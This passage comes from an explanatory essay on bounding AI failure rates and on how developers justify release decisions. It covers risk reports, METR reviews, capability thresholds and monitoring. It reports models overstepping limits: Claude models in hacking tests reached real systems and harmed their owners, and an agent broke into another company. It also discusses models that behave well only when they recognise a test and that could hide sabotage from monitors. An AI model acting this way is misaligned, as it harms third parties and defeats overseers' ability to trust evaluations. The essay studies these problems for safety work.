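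Cho and Sun tested the method on programming tasks. It released wrong programs early less often than rules based on confidence or stable scores did, and it still released answers to many of the tasks that the system eventually solved. The guarantee holds only if wrong answers in service score no better than those in the pool, so the developer has to rebuild the pool whenever the model, the checker or the kind of task changes.

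The 5% is the share of impossible tasks for which the system releases an answer, but users care about the share of released answers that are wrong. If the system can solve 70% of its tasks and releases an answer to 80% of those, only 2.6% of its releases concern impossible tasks. If it can solve just 10%, the figure is 36%. So an agent's answers become less reliable as its work gets harder, even if the rule stays the same. These figures leave out any wrong answers to tasks the system could have solved.

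### Which conditions fail for general-purpose models

**Some users look for failures.** A bound estimated from randomly drawn queries applies to users who aren't looking for failures. Attackers change their queries until one works. In the example above, an attacker who found the query with a 6.5% chance of success and sent it 50 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in service resemble those in the test, and they note that they did not study attackers who adapt.

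**The range of uses is open-ended.** Two investigations of models from the AI company Anthropic found very different rates of similar behaviour. One covered a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% upper bound of about 34%.

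The second investigation covered four incidents in other hacking tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. That is a rate of about one in 120 million. This rate and the earlier one are both counted correctly, but they differ by a factor of 25 million because nearly all of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where such an incident could hardly occur. Without an agreed operational profile, a developer could defend either figure.

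Correct behaviour is hard to judge. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which staff noticed only while collecting material for an outside evaluator. In the larger search, an automatic filter selected 9.2 million transcripts and a Claude model reviewed them. The oracle, which judges whether behaviour is correct, was therefore a language model from the company under investigation, and it did not review any transcript the filter had left out.

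**Models can recognise a test.** If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. This has the same effect as an oracle that misses failures. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1% if the model recognised none of the tests and 1% if it recognised 90% of them. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no useful bound. A tester can estimate the share of tests recognised from what the model writes while it works, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

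Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this problem among the limitations of the company's own safety argument, warning that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that makes this mistake may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so although the incidents harmed the owners of real systems, they do not show how the models would behave if they knew the systems were real.

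### What AI companies use instead

The large AI companies base much of their release decisions on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for example at hacking or AI research, beyond which a company commits to stronger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model known as Astra after it crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August the company said it would slow development further while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported three days later. This followed an incident in which an agent under test had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

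A model below the threshold is supposed to be safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Showing that requires an upper bound on the model's ability, which testers get by finding tasks it fails. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound without developing harder tasks. On the available evidence, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Even a correct judgement like this soon goes out of date, because developers design each new model to be more capable.

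Anthropic had faced the same difficulty. According to its report on Opus 4.6, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for models more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. The conclusions of these reports are also judgements, which the company expresses in words rather than numbers.

| Report | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|
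| Pilot report, October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Company-wide report, August 2026 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the third from Anthropic's report on that model. The third is higher than the "very low" rating in a company-wide report from February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

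The August report's chain of claims includes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that show up across most situations, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall risk depends on the product of such probabilities, which can't be calculated from these phrases without choosing numbers for them. A reader who takes the first to mean 0.1% and thinks the safeguards would fail 30% of the time gets 0.03%. A reader who chooses 5% and 50% gets 2.5%, more than 80 times as much.

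Several of the report's claims also depend on its first, that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to hide sabotage. Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that little exists, which is reasonable only if models cannot hide it. If the first claim is wrong, the claims that rely on it fail together. Littlewood and Rushby dealt with such shared mistakes by adding a separate term for them, and a numerical version of Anthropic's argument would need one as well.

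### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports three times in 2026. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument about misalignment. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so they could judge the argument but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

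METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November with much more access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two organisations with access to internal evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. If the threshold had been defined as a measured rate with a stated confidence, it would have been clear, though they could still have argued about the data.

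Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must set such lines in advance. For each serious risk it identifies, a developer must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and allow a safety margin. It also commits to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code does not require a failure rate, and it lets the company set the tiers, much as the EU's rules for automated vehicles let the manufacturer set its acceptance criteria.

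### Numbers or judgement

One argument for numerical thresholds is that verbal ratings are imprecise. When Anthropic's risk rating rose from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell how much the risk had increased or at what point the company would have to stop. Numbers can also account for scale, since "rare" may mean one event or a thousand depending on the number of queries, and they let a regulator add up the risks from several companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, but does not argue for numerical thresholds.

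Cotra's essay also gives the best arguments against using the rule for AI models. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that improve AI systems might suddenly become far more capable. If a company announced a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the figure would rest almost entirely on prior belief rather than tests, but readers might trust it as much as they trust Sizewell B's 5,000 simulated demands.

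A precise risk estimate can also assume a safeguard that is not in place. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors. Any estimate that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong for those chats, however careful the calculation.

The objection is convincing for the total risk of catastrophe but much weaker for behaviour that testers can count. A company could commit in advance to a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a specified set of agent tasks, test whether the rate is below that maximum at a stated confidence level, and publish the result. It could also plant known violations among its agents' activity and put an upper bound on the share its monitoring misses. If the monitors caught all 3,000 of 3,000 planted violations, the company could be 95% confident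 that they miss fewer than one in 1,000 violations of the planted kinds. Neither figure would bound the risk of catastrophe, but each would replace one of the words in the argument with a number an outsider could check.

Such measurements would also have to continue between releases. The most capable model in Anthropic's August report was an internal model the company had no plans to release, so a rule applied only at public release would not have covered it. METR (2026) regards periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment than the current practice of assessing a single model when it goes on sale.
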